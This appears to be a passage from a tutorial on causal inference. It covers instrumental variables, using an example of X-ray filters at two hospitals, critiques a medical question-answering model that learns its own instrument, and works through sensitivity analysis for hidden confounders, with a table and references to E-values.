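An instrument is a variable I that influences M, is independent of the hidden confounder, and affects A only through M. Suppose the hospitals apply an image filter to a random half of all X-rays, and the filter raises the share of images with the opacity feature by 0.10. If the share of pneumonia labels then rises by 0.02, the effect of M on A is 0.02/0.10 = 0.20. This ratio equals the ATE if the effect is the same for everyone. The hospital does not bias it, because the filtered images were chosen at random.

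Even a small violation can bias the estimate substantially. If Hospital 1 supplied 52.5% of the filtered images and 47.5% of the others, the feature would differ by 0.13 between the two groups and the label by 0.046, so the estimate would be 0.35 instead of 0.20.

A model by Xu and colleagues that answers medical questions learns its instrument from the same images and questions it uses as input. One encoder processes these inputs, and two small networks turn its output into the instrument, a vector I, and a second vector that represents the hidden confounder. Three training losses reduce I's statistical dependence on the confounder vector, increase its dependence on the merged representation M, and reduce its dependence on the answer. The model then computes a new representation from I alone.

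The loss makes I independent of a vector that the network learned, but nothing makes this vector correspond to the real hidden confounder. In the published objective, the confounder vector appears in no other loss, so the network could meet the requirement by giving every input the same confounder vector. This would still allow I to encode the hospital, which is visible in the image. Removing this loss lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 points, but accuracy does not measure independence from an unrecorded variable.

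The loss on the answer is wrong for a different reason. An instrument should affect A only through M, but if M affects A, then I and A must be related. In the filter example, the 0.02 difference in labels reveals the effect. Reducing the dependence between I and A pushes that difference towards zero. It also conflicts with the main training objective, since the model must predict the answer from a representation computed from I.

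Independence from the hidden confounder has to come from how the data were generated. A researcher could create it by randomly altering some images before radiologists label them, provided the alteration changes only the feature under study. No training objective can confirm it afterwards. *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders* similarly describes the assumptions behind proxies and instruments as typically untestable.

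### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

If no assumption is convincing, the analyst can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to produce the observed difference by itself. In the two-hospital example, the bias was the gap in hospital shares (0.6) times the difference in pneumonia rates (0.4), or 0.24. The same product gives the bias from any yes-or-no confounder that raises the rate equally at both values of M.

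The product must reach 0.44 to explain away the whole difference. The table also applies when an analyst has recorded the hospital and adjusted for it, but worries that another hidden factor accounts for the remaining 0.20. The gap is then measured within each hospital.

| Gap in how common the hidden factor is, with and without the feature | Increase in the pneumonia rate needed to explain 0.44 | Increase needed to explain 0.20 |
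|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | impossible | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | impossible | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The hospital, a recorded confounder, is a useful benchmark for hidden ones. A hidden factor as strong as the hospital would produce a bias of 0.24, which is larger than the remaining effect of 0.20 and could therefore explain all of it. Patient age is a plausible hidden confounder. If, within each hospital, older patients made up 55% of the images with the opacity and 45% of the others, and their pneumonia rate were 0.4 higher than that of younger patients, the bias would be only 0.04, and an effect of 0.16 would remain. Judging whether these figures are realistic requires radiologists' knowledge of their patients' ages.

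Common versions of this calculation include the E-value, which gives the required strength of hidden confounding as a single number, and a method by Cinelli and Hazlett that compares hidden confounders with recorded ones. D'Amour recommends sensitivity analysis for studies with many treatments. In those studies, a factor model can narrow the range of possible effects, as in the calculation that gave −0.06 to 0.65. The analyst can do sensitivity analysis after choosing the model that best fits the data, so an existing network needs no retraining.
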